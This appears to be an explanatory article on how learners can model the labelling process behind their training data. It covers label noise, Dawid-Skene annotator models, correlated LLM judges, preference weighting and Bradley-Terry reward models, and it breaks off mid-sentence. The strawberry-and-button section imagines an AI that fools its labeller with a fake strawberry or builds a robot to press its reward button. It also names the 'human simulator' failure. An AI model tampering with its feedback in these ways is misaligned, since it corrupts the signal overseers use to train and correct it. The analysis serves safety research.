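# When a learner models where its training labels come from

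## A training label is an event with causes

Supervised learning is machine learning from labelled examples. Each example pairs an item, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the word "strawberry", and training adjusts a program (the learner) until it can label new items. In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the learner the right action. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In both cases a person or a program has to produce the feedback. The word "label" can cover any recorded judgement that trains a learner, whether a category, a comparison between two answers, a score or a reward.

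The usual treatment assumes this feedback is correct. The introduction to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning describes a label as the correct action for a situation, supplied by a knowledgeable supervisor. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) states the idea formally before complicating it. The data are pairs (x, y), where x is an item and y is its true label. Training searches for the function f with the lowest average loss, where the loss penalizes the gap between f(x) and y. In this picture, a target function gives every item its right answer, and each label is one value of that function.

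Similarly, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, places the computation of reward outside the agent, because that computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know a good deal about how its reward arises, as long as it cannot alter the computation at will.

These simplifications are convenient and often harmless, but a label is also an event. Someone looked at an item and formed a judgement, which may have been wrong, and a machine stored the result. This chain of events is the labelling process. The latent truth is the fact that the label should report, which the learner never observes directly. A learner that is good at finding patterns may find them in the labelling process as well as in the items. It can then correct for a careless judge, or end up aiming at the judge's approval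 instead of the truth.

### The strawberry and the button

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a wiki page last edited in 2016. Someone wants an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam, and must first teach it what counts as success. User1 places objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each press is a positive label. After training, the AI will fetch or make objects itself, possibly with User2 still at the button.

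The causal chain behind each positive label runs like this:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it to be a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The trainers want the AI to learn the concept in the middle, a strawberry on the pedestal. Other concepts also separate the positive cases from the negative ones, such as "objects from strawberry farms", "things that make User2 think of a strawberry" and "any event that ends with the button going down". If User1 only ever shows real strawberries and obvious non-strawberries, and User2 never makes a mistake, all of these concepts, including the intended one, fit the data perfectly.

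Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and her finger hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither the facts about strawberries and farms nor User2's idea of a strawberry can explain that label. A concept of "whatever presses the button" can, since a peel on the control room floor makes a stray press more likely. Similarly, if a convincing fake gets into the training set, a concept that includes what fools User2 predicts the label correctly, while the concept of a real strawberry does not.

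A concept late in the causal chain accounts for earlier causes of a button press, such as an object being strawberry-shaped, but a concept early in the chain can't account for accidents that happen later. So if predictive accuracy is all that counts, Yudkowsky argues, the best model of the labels will always be whatever makes the button go down, provided the learner understands enough of the chain. An AI that knows about fruit but nothing about people can't use User2's psychology to predict the labels. It may learn about people only later, after its trainers are satisfied that it learned the right concept.

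### What the errors are worth in bits

A sensible learner balances how well a hypothesis fits the labels against how complex it is, because a curve that passes through every data point usually predicts new points badly. The minimum description length principle makes this tradeoff exact. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives its simplest version, which chooses the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D given the hypothesis. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), so more surprising labels need more bits.

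Suppose 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong. Under the hypothesis "strawberry plus random error", each label has a 0.98 probability of matching the truth. Encoding a correct label then takes −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.029 bits, and encoding a wrong one takes −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.64 bits. The 980 correct labels take 28.6 bits and the 20 wrong ones take 112.9, for a total of about 141 bits. A rival hypothesis that predicts every label, including the errors, needs no extra bits to encode the labels. It is preferred if describing it takes fewer than 141 bits more than describing the strawberry hypothesis.

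That is only about 18 characters of plain text, and a model of User2's eyesight, habits and footing would hardly fit. But the number of bits such a model can save grows with the number of labels, while its description stays the same length. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the random-error hypothesis needs about 14,100 bits, or roughly 300 words of English. An error rate of 2% is not high. Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets. At that rate the random-error hypothesis needs 209 bits per 1,000 labels.

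The result assumes that the strawberry hypothesis is right about every item, that its stated error rate is the actual one, and that the learner picks hypotheses by total description length or something close to it. Grünwald warns that L(H) also depends on the code, so the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. This could matter in practice, because a learner that already has a good model of people from learning to predict what they write needs only a pointer to that model, not a new description of User2.

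The most important assumption is that the errors are predictable. If User2's slips follow no pattern that the learner can observe, a hypothesis can only account for them by listing them. Listing which 20 labels out of 1,000 are wrong takes about 138 bits, plus a few more to state that there are 20, so the saving disappears, and the list doesn't help predict the next label. A hypothesis that predicts half of the errors and treats the other half as random needs about 81 bits for the data, roughly 60 fewer than the random-error hypothesis.

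### Which errors a learner could predict

Label noise is any difference between labels and the latent truth. Researchers classify it by what the errors depend on. With random (or symmetric) noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong, and the errors are spread evenly across the other classes. With class-dependent noise, the errors depend on the true class. For example, Song and colleagues note that a dog is more likely to be mislabeled "cat" than "fish". A table of the probability of each recorded class given each true class fully describes this kind of noise.

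Item-dependent noise also varies within a class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes the probability of a recorded label ỹ as P(ỹ | x, y), which depends on both the item x and its true class y. The standard example, given in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), is a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) makes the probability depend on the annotator too, meaning the person or program that supplies the label, and treats item-dependent noise as the special case of a single annotator.

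Any of these kinds of error can be systematic, meaning that it recurs whenever some condition holds. The condition can lie in the class, the item, the annotator or the room. The bits calculation depends on whether an error is systematic, which in turn depends on what the learner can observe. User2's slip looks random to a learner that sees only the pedestal, but a learner with a second camera on the control room floor can see its cause.

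Real human labelling errors have structure. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel its 50,000 training images, with three workers labelling each image. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and taking the majority vote of the three reduced this to 9%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs, which is an example of class-dependent error.

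To test whether errors depended only on the class, Wei and colleagues split the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures and compared the pattern of labels across clusters. If only the class mattered, the patterns should have matched those of artificial class-dependent noise. They did not, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 10⁻³⁶). Networks with ordinary training also scored between 4 and 9 percentage points lower when trained on the human errors than on artificial errors with the same class-by-class rates. Some of the "errors" were debatable, though. In a companion set with 100 classes, the official label for a picture of a man holding a flatfish was "flatfish", but workers tended to say "man".

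*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows from survey research and psychology to split an annotator's error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable habits and passing lapses such as tiredness. The paper tests this on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, but the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves, so it partly restates the disagreement it is used to explain. It is more telling that surface features such as sentence length and shared vocabulary predicted almost nothing about the errors. A learner would have to understand the sentences fairly well to predict where people mislabel them, which fits Yudkowsky's condition about the learner's ability.

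Chew and colleagues also allow for questions on which each annotator may have their own stable answer, such as whether a remark is offensive. There may then be no single latent truth to recover, and modelling the annotator is part of describing what the label means.

Information about who made an example can help a model predict the recorded answer, even when it has no bearing on which answer is right. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) gave a language model an extra input identifying the worker who wrote each example. Accuracy rose on all three data sets, from 52.2% to 56.4% on one, although the gain on another was too small to rule out chance. The workers wrote the text as well as choosing the answers, so the experiment does not separate their habits of judgement from their habits of writing.

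### What trained networks do with wrong labels

A network can match a wrong label without modelling what caused it. In the experiments in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), networks fitted 99 to 100% of their wrong labels after long enough training. An audit of the finished network could still separate wrong labels from right ones with high accuracy, using the direction in which each example pulls on the network's parameters. This suggests that the network had stored many of the errors as exceptions, like the earlier list of 20 positions.

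Whether a network learns errors as a pattern depends on their structure. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong "student" models on labels from weaker models, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine more capable than themselves. In one synthetic test, they kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and varied the kind of mistake. When they flipped labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes came from a simpler model that the student could reproduce exactly, the student did little better than that model and copied many of its errors. In an extreme version, they included the weak model's answer in the question. The student then recovered 0.2% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels, compared with around 20% on the original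 tasks.

Their main experiments were more encouraging because larger students copied the weak model's errors less than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues were wary of this result because their students had no special practice at imitating weak models, whereas future systems that learn from human text will probably be very good at predicting human judgements. Such a system might report what a person would say instead of what it has worked out for itself, a failure known as the human simulator.

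Direct evidence also supports only part of the bits argument. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that just reproduced these frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the right answer, measured against all the wrong answers the error generator could produce. A model with 86 million parameters put 59% there when the errors were unpredictable and about 49% when they followed one consistent false rule. A larger model put about 55% there when the wrong answer was chosen at random and 43% when the model could learn which wrong answer to expect, though it still gave the right answer more probability than the expected wrong one.

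Predictability therefore matters, as the argument requires. But Krestnikov also made a false rule steadily longer, from one stored constant to 64, and the extra length gave the right answer no added advantage. The 141 bits are best read as a calculation about an ideal learner. Actual networks are sensitive to whether errors are learnable, but there is no sign so far that they weigh errors by description length.

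Learning the errors in training labels makes a learner less accurate about the world. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers systems that identify which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Conventional systems had scored 79 to 83% for a decade. The researchers had a frontier language model relabel the standard training corpus, then retrained three of these systems with nothing else changed. Their scores rose by several points.

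### Experiments that always favour the button

The learner has only watched so far, but in the strawberry example it will later act. Yudkowsky explains why it still could not find out what its trainers meant by experimenting. If the AI is unsure whether the label tracks strawberries or User2's opinion, it can make a realistic plastic strawberry, and User2 will press the button. If it is unsure whether the label tracks her opinion or the button, it can build a robot that presses the button when User2 sees no strawberry, and the label will be positive. Any experiment that separates two of these concepts favours the one further downstream, because the AI can read the result only from the button. Adding a third person with an override button does not change this, since her judgement and her button are further links in the causal chain that the AI can model and get round.

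The experiments correctly show what causes the label. But the trainers meant the label as evidence about something else, and reading the button cannot reveal that intention.

With the plastic strawberry, the labelling process runs as usual, and the AI exploits an existing systematic error by finding an input that the process labels wrongly. The robot interferes with the process itself, so the recorded label no longer reflects what it should. The usual word for this is tampering. People can tamper too, as when an adversary manipulates labels in the label-flipping attacks that Song and colleagues mention. A learner with a fixed data set can learn from errors of every kind but cannot tamper. An agent that can act on the channel that carries its reward can tamper, and Sutton and Barto's assumption about reward then no longer holds.

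Yudkowsky thinks the problem might be solvable and considers three approaches. The AI could stay close to the positive cases it saw in training, down to buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could describe the rival concepts to its trainers and ask which one they meant, without testing them on real objects. Or the designers could restrict the learned concept to properties of the object on the pedestal and exclude any route through User2 or the button. He worries that, under the last approach, a sufficiently elaborate list of the object's properties might amount to a description of what User2 will accept, and would therefore fit the labels better. He suggests testing whether an algorithm can keep to the compact concept in toy versions of the set-up, with a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and a button that the AI can reach.

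### Three questions for any learner

Whether a model of the labelling process helps or does damage depends on the particular system. Three questions bring out most of what matters:

1. Does the learner represent the labelling process?
2. Does training select it for matching the label, or for matching the latent truth?
3. Can its outputs change the labels?

Modeling the process that produces labels is not a fault in itself. A statistician needs a model of the annotators to estimate which ones are careless and discount their mistakes. How a learner uses such a model depends on what training selects for. Selecting for the truth is hard because the truth can't be observed directly. It requires something beyond the raw labels, such as a set of carefully checked answers or an assumption about how errors arise. A classifier's outputs may have no influence on its labels while it learns from a stored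 data set, but a great deal of influence once people label what it produces.

The answers can also change over the life of one system. Early in training, the strawberry AI has no model of User2 and cannot affect her button presses, though training selects it for matching them. Later it may learn how she sees and when she makes mistakes. This improves its predictions of the button, though its behaviour may look the same in ordinary cases. If training still rewards matching the button once the AI can place its own objects on the pedestal, a convincing plastic strawberry earns the same label as a real one. If the AI can also reach the button, it can press it without using a strawberry at all.

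## Estimating annotators' error rates without knowing the right answers

Medicine dealt with unreliable labels long before machine learning did. A clinician's reading of a patient may be wrong, and often there is no better measurement to check it against. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard, meaning a reference that can be treated as the truth. They also warn against using one judge, such as the most senior clinician, as the gold standard, because that person's mistakes then distort everyone else's estimated error rates.

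Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate individual clinicians' error rates from their disagreements alone. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each patient once. Each patient therefore had seven ratings, but the correct rating was not known for any of them.

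### Confusion matrices and the likelihood

A confusion matrix describes an annotator's errors, with a row for each true category and a column for each recorded category. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j records category l when the true category is k. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of recording each category correctly.

A single accuracy figure would hide much of how an annotator's error rate varies with the true answer. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted confusion matrices to the judgements of five dentists who looked for tooth decay on X-rays. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones. The fifth was much better at spotting decay than at recognising a healthy tooth.

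Let πₖ be the share of patients whose true category is k, and let yᵢⱼ be annotator j's rating of patient i. If the patient's true category were known to be k, the probability of that patient's ratings would be the product of the matching matrix entries. Since nobody knows the category, the model adds up the possibilities, weighting each by how common it is, and then multiplies across patients:

P(all ratings) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

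This is the likelihood, and the best estimates are the matrices and category shares that maximise it. If the true categories were known, the matrices could easily be found by counting, but inferring the categories is easy only when the matrices are known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the two.

1. Start with rough probabilities for each patient's true category. The share of ratings that each category received will do, so a patient with five 2s out of seven starts with a 5/7 probability of being a 2.
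2. Maximisation: treat these probabilities as fractional counts. To get θⱼ(k, l), add up the probability of category k over the patients to whom annotator j gave rating l, and divide by the total for all the patients j rated. The new πₖ is the average probability of category k.
3. Expectation: hold the matrices fixed and apply Bayes' rule to each patient. For each category k, multiply πₖ by the entry θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) for every rating, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.
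4. Repeat the maximisation and expectation steps until the numbers stop changing.

As an example of the expectation step, suppose that annotator A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. A says yes to an item, while B and C say no. If the truth is yes, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With even prior odds, the probability of yes is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so A's vote outweighs the other two. It would take six annotators of B's quality to outvote A. The result also depends on the base rate. If only one item in five is a yes, the same three votes give a probability of 50%.

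In the next maximisation step, A gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this item, and B and C get 0.2 each. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". No round can lower the likelihood, although the algorithm may stop at a local maximum.

When Pullin and colleagues refitted the anaesthetists' data, they estimated that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that most errors were off by one category. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model assigned almost all the probability to a single category. For one of the others, it assigned about 40% to category 1 and 60% to category 2. They used a Bayesian version of the model partly because EM tends to return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. With only 45 patients, EM can give a mistake zero probability just because an anaesthetist happened not to make it.

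### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

A simple case shows why disagreements can reveal who is right. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions, both answers are equally common, and each annotator is equally accurate on both. For an annotator with accuracy a, let b = 2a − 1, so b is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If two annotators err independently, they agree on a share (1 + b₁b₂)/2 of the items. A and B from the example should therefore agree on 58% of the items, as should A and C, while B and C should agree on only 52%.

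We can calculate A's accuracy from those three rates without knowing any correct answers. For each pair of annotators, c is twice their agreement rate minus one, which equals the product of their b values. A's value therefore satisfies b² = c(AB) × c(AC) / c(BC) = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so b is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%.

The agreement rate between two annotators isn't enough to determine both of their accuracies. Agreement of 58% fits a pair with accuracies of 90% and 60%, but also a pair who are each right 70% of the time. Walter and Irwig give the general rule that estimating error rates from fewer than three ratings of each person requires extra constraints.

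A model is identifiable if enough data would pin down its parameters. Two assumptions do most of the work here:

- **Errors are independent given the truth.** Once the true category is fixed, knowing that one annotator was wrong says nothing about whether another was. This is what allows the likelihood to multiply the annotators' probabilities together.
- **Annotators are better than chance, at least on the whole.** The equation b² = 0.64 also has the solution b = −0.8. A world in which every annotator is usually wrong and every true answer is reversed would produce exactly the same votes. With four categories, there are 24 ways to rename the categories without changing the likelihood.

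Modelers usually impose the second assumption through the prior. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, suggests giving each diagonal entry of each matrix a prior weight of 2.5 times the number of categories and every other entry a weight of 1. With four categories, this means expecting annotators to be right about 77% of the time before seeing any data.

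Identifiable error rates can be recovered only with enough data. In the example, the value for B and C is only 0.04, and measuring it to within 0.01 takes around 10,000 items.

### When annotators share an error

Suppose that C stops looking at the items and copies B. Both are still right 60% of the time, and each still agrees with A on 58% of items, but they now always agree with each other. The same equations now give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 58%. A is the best annotator but appears only slightly better than chance, because the method in effect treats the answers B and C share as the truth. The calculation cannot separate agreement due to a common source from agreement due to both being right.

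The same doubt can arise with real ratings. The dentists' data include 789 teeth in which only the fifth dentist saw decay. The fitted model gives that dentist a high false-alarm rate, which may well be correct. But the votes could look much the same if the other four dentists all tended to miss faint decay. The independence assumption is also doubtful for the anaesthetists' data, because the model counts one person's three readings of the same form as independent evidence.

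Adding more annotators does not necessarily help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves this for a case in which every judge beats chance. When the true answer is no, the judges vote fairly independently and mostly say no. When the true answer is yes, their votes are strongly correlated, so they usually agree on yes but sometimes agree on no. A method that assumes independence treats a large majority of noes as overwhelming evidence for no, so its error rate does not approach zero as judges are added. A method that models the correlation can treat strong agreement in either direction as a sign of yes, and its error rate does approach zero. This works only because the judges' votes are strongly correlated for just one of the two answers, which is a rather special case.

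### Panels of language-model judges

Language models make many of the same mistakes. This weakens the now common practice of having several models judge another model's outputs and vote, which is meant to cancel out their individual errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company. When a model judged weaker models, it overstated their accuracy because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

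Some of this overlap must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the two effects. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

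effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Simulated independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, while the real panel reached 72.0%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of this gap. Ambiguous items complicate the comparison because they may have no single right answer, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent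 to only 2.67 independent judges.

On this data set, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% from a simple majority vote of the panel. On another task, it did slightly better than the majority, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known answers raised the score on the first data set only from 72.0% to 72.2%, so better weights could not recover the missing information.

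Newer judges are more accurate, but that has not made their errors more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The 95% interval for their error correlation is wide, from 0.42 to 0.68, because each judge made only about 32 errors in 400 comparisons.

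The effective number measures how much the votes vary together and does not predict accuracy directly. Adding small models to a panel of frontier models raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three strongest judges alone were more accurate (93.3%) than the mixed panel (91.5%).

One response is to model the dependence between annotators. Balasubramanian and colleagues added a term for each pair of judges, describing how strongly their votes are correlated. With six judges, their most flexible version reached 90% accuracy on judging whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. On toxic comments it scored 79% against 72%, and on summaries 68% against 61%. These gains are substantial, but if every judge has the same blind spot, the votes may not reveal it. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the panel against a small set of trusted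 examples, which adds information from outside the labelling process.

Small evaluation sets cause a separate problem. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, and with 50 items most of them are nearly empty. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the matrix with five numbers per judge: one for how closely the judge's scores follow an item's estimated quality, and four for the judge's cutoffs between ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.556 for this method and 0.555 for Dawid and Skene's. With 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.550 and 0.529. The weights *AGORA* gave to judges also tracked their agreement with people fairly well. The method still assumes that judges err independently once an item's quality is fixed.

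### One matrix for a whole training set

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per item, but large training sets often keep only one. In the 2010s, researchers adapted the idea by using a single confusion matrix for the whole labelling process. They called it a noise transition matrix, T, where T(i, j) is the probability that an item of true class i is labelled j.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) changes the loss to correct for wrong labels in two-class problems. Suppose that 20% of labels in each class are flipped. For an item labelled yes, the corrected loss is (0.8 × the loss for yes − 0.2 × the loss for no) / 0.6, and the formula for no swaps the two losses. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss for the true label. With enough data, a learner trained on the noisy labels can therefore reach the same result as it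 would with correct ones.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2017) extended loss correction to networks with many classes. Its "backward" correction uses the inverse of T to adjust the losses, much as in the two-class formula. Its "forward" correction adjusts the predictions instead. If a network gives a picture a 95% chance of being a dog and a 5% chance of being a cat, and 10% of each class is mislabelled as the other, then the label "dog" has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Training compares this figure with the recorded label. After training, the designers remove T, which models the labeller, and keep the part of the network that predicts the animal.

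To estimate T, Patrini and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the noisy labels and found the item it most confidently placed in each class. They assumed that this item belonged to the class, so the network's label probabilities for it gave that class's row of T. The method requires at least one unmistakable example of every class.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) uses a similar estimate to find individual mistakes. A network predicts the label of each item without having trained on that item. The threshold for "dog" is the average predicted probability of "dog" among items that carry that label. If an item labelled "cat" has a predicted probability of "dog" above that threshold, the method counts it as a probable dog with the wrong label. Counting such cases for every pair of classes gives an estimate of how often each confusion occurs and a list of suspect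 items. The earlier estimate of label errors in popular test sets came from this method followed by human checks, which confirmed about half of the suspects.

### Errors that depend on the item

All of these methods assume that errors depend only on the true class, but Wei and colleagues showed, using relabelled images, that this is not true of human errors. Letting error rates vary by item creates a problem that more data of the same kind cannot solve.

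Suppose that items like a blurry photograph get the label "cat" 70% of the time. They may all be cats, with annotators mislabeling 30% of them. They could also all be dogs that annotators mislabel 70% of the time, or a mixture of 70% cats and 30% dogs with perfect labels. The data determine only P(label | item), which is the sum over true classes of P(class | item) × P(label | item, class), and many pairs of factors give the same sum. If a single matrix T of error rates applies to every item, clear photographs can reveal the error rates for blurry ones, but not if every item has its own matrix.

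A designer who doesn't know the right answers can estimate error rates by making extra assumptions, such as that no item is mislabelled more than half the time, that similar items have similar error rates, or that a set of carefully checked labels is representative. Having several annotators label each item also helps if their errors are independent. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009 and that Ahn uses for comparison, gives each annotator an ability and each item a difficulty. In GLAD, a competent annotator's accuracy falls towards 50% as items get harder, but never below it. The model can therefore describe a blurry photograph but not a convincing plastic strawberry, which most people would get wrong.

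### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to training language models on human preferences, where several people say which of two answers is more helpful. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), gives each annotator a confusion matrix with three categories: one answer is better, the other is better, or they tie. EM estimates the matrices and the probable true preference for each pair. RGPO then drops the pairs estimated to be ties and trains on the rest.

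RGPO also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. An annotator's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries in their matrix. For each pair, RGPO ignores votes for a tie, weights the other votes by reliability, and calculates each side's share. It then computes s = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of that split in bits, so s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even one. The pair's weight in training is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how steeply the weight rises. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a pair that splits three to two has a weight of 0.51. The adjustment is fairly mild, since even an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5.

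Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three existing training methods and tried each on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One data set had 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the other had 11,824 comparisons. They measured RGPO against ordinary training on an unweighted vote, using three benchmark scores, which gave 36 results. RGPO scored higher in 32 of them, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 involved SimPO, a method that was unstable on the second data set. On that data set, one model scored 6.1% on a set of hard questions with ordinary SimPO and 26.1% with RGPO added, but it had scored 36.9% before any of this training. With the more common method, Direct Preference Optimization, RGPO raised the same model's score on these questions from 43.7% to 46.6% on the first data set.

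Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating the preferences. In that last case, the score fell to 42.5% without the estimation step and to 45.4% without the weighting. The estimation step also classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the unweighted vote, so part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs. Dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about gave a score of 45.2%, achieving more than half of the improvement on this benchmark, though it did less well on the others.

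The reliability scores should be treated with caution. Most of the very low ones belonged to people who had labelled only a few pairs, too few for a stable estimate. The second data set did not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the record as a stand-in for a person. The confusion matrix has no term for difficulty, so someone who happened to get harder pairs could look careless, although Huang and colleagues argue that the scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons. Both benchmarks also use language models as judges, which can introduce shared errors.

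RGPO assumes that each pair has one underlying preference, which Huang and colleagues describe as a statistical summary and not an objectively correct answer. It will still rate annotators as unreliable if they consistently want something different from the majority. And if most annotators are impressed by the same superficial feature, such as a confident tone, their agreement will raise their reliability scores and give the pairs they misjudge more weight in training.

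## Human comparisons as training data for a reward model

RGPO reweights the comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer the model tries, which is far more than people could judge. RLHF therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers in their place.

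Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Train a language model on answers written by people, so that it learns to follow instructions.
2. Generate two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Repeat this for many prompts.
3. Take a language model, replace the final layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it until preferred answers get higher numbers. This is the reward model.
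4. Train the language model by reinforcement to produce answers with high rewards, minus a penalty that grows as its answers become less like those of the model from step 1.

The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Step 3 needs an annotator model, a description of how people's choices depend on the quality of the answers. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. With a reliability parameter β, it is:

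P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r_A − r_B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, meaning how good each one is by the annotator's own standards. If A's reward is higher by 1, an annotator with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random. Errors also become rarer as the gap in reward widens, which a confusion matrix can't represent.

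Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The training loss for this comparison is −log sigmoid(r_second − r_first), which is 0.69 when the reward model scores the answers equally, 0.13 when it scores the second higher by 2, and 2.13 when it scores the first higher by 2. Training therefore raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other.

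Only differences between rewards affect the formula, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its output. This is harmless, because the best behaviour also stays the same. If people follow the formula with a positive β and see everything that happens, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every course of events up to an added constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof of this result.

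β itself is harder to pin down, because it only ever appears multiplied by the reward gap. An 88% preference fits a gap of 1 with β = 2, and equally a gap of 4 with β = 0.5. The version that Liu and colleagues present has no β at all, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone. A reward model fitted that way turns an 88% preference into a gap of 2 and a 62% preference into a gap of 0.5. If the real gap was 1 both times, and people were simply less careful with the second kind of question, the reward model will understate how much quality matters there.

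### The same choices with the preferences reversed

Nothing in the comparisons shows that β is positive. Reverse the sign of β and of every reward, and the two minus signs cancel:

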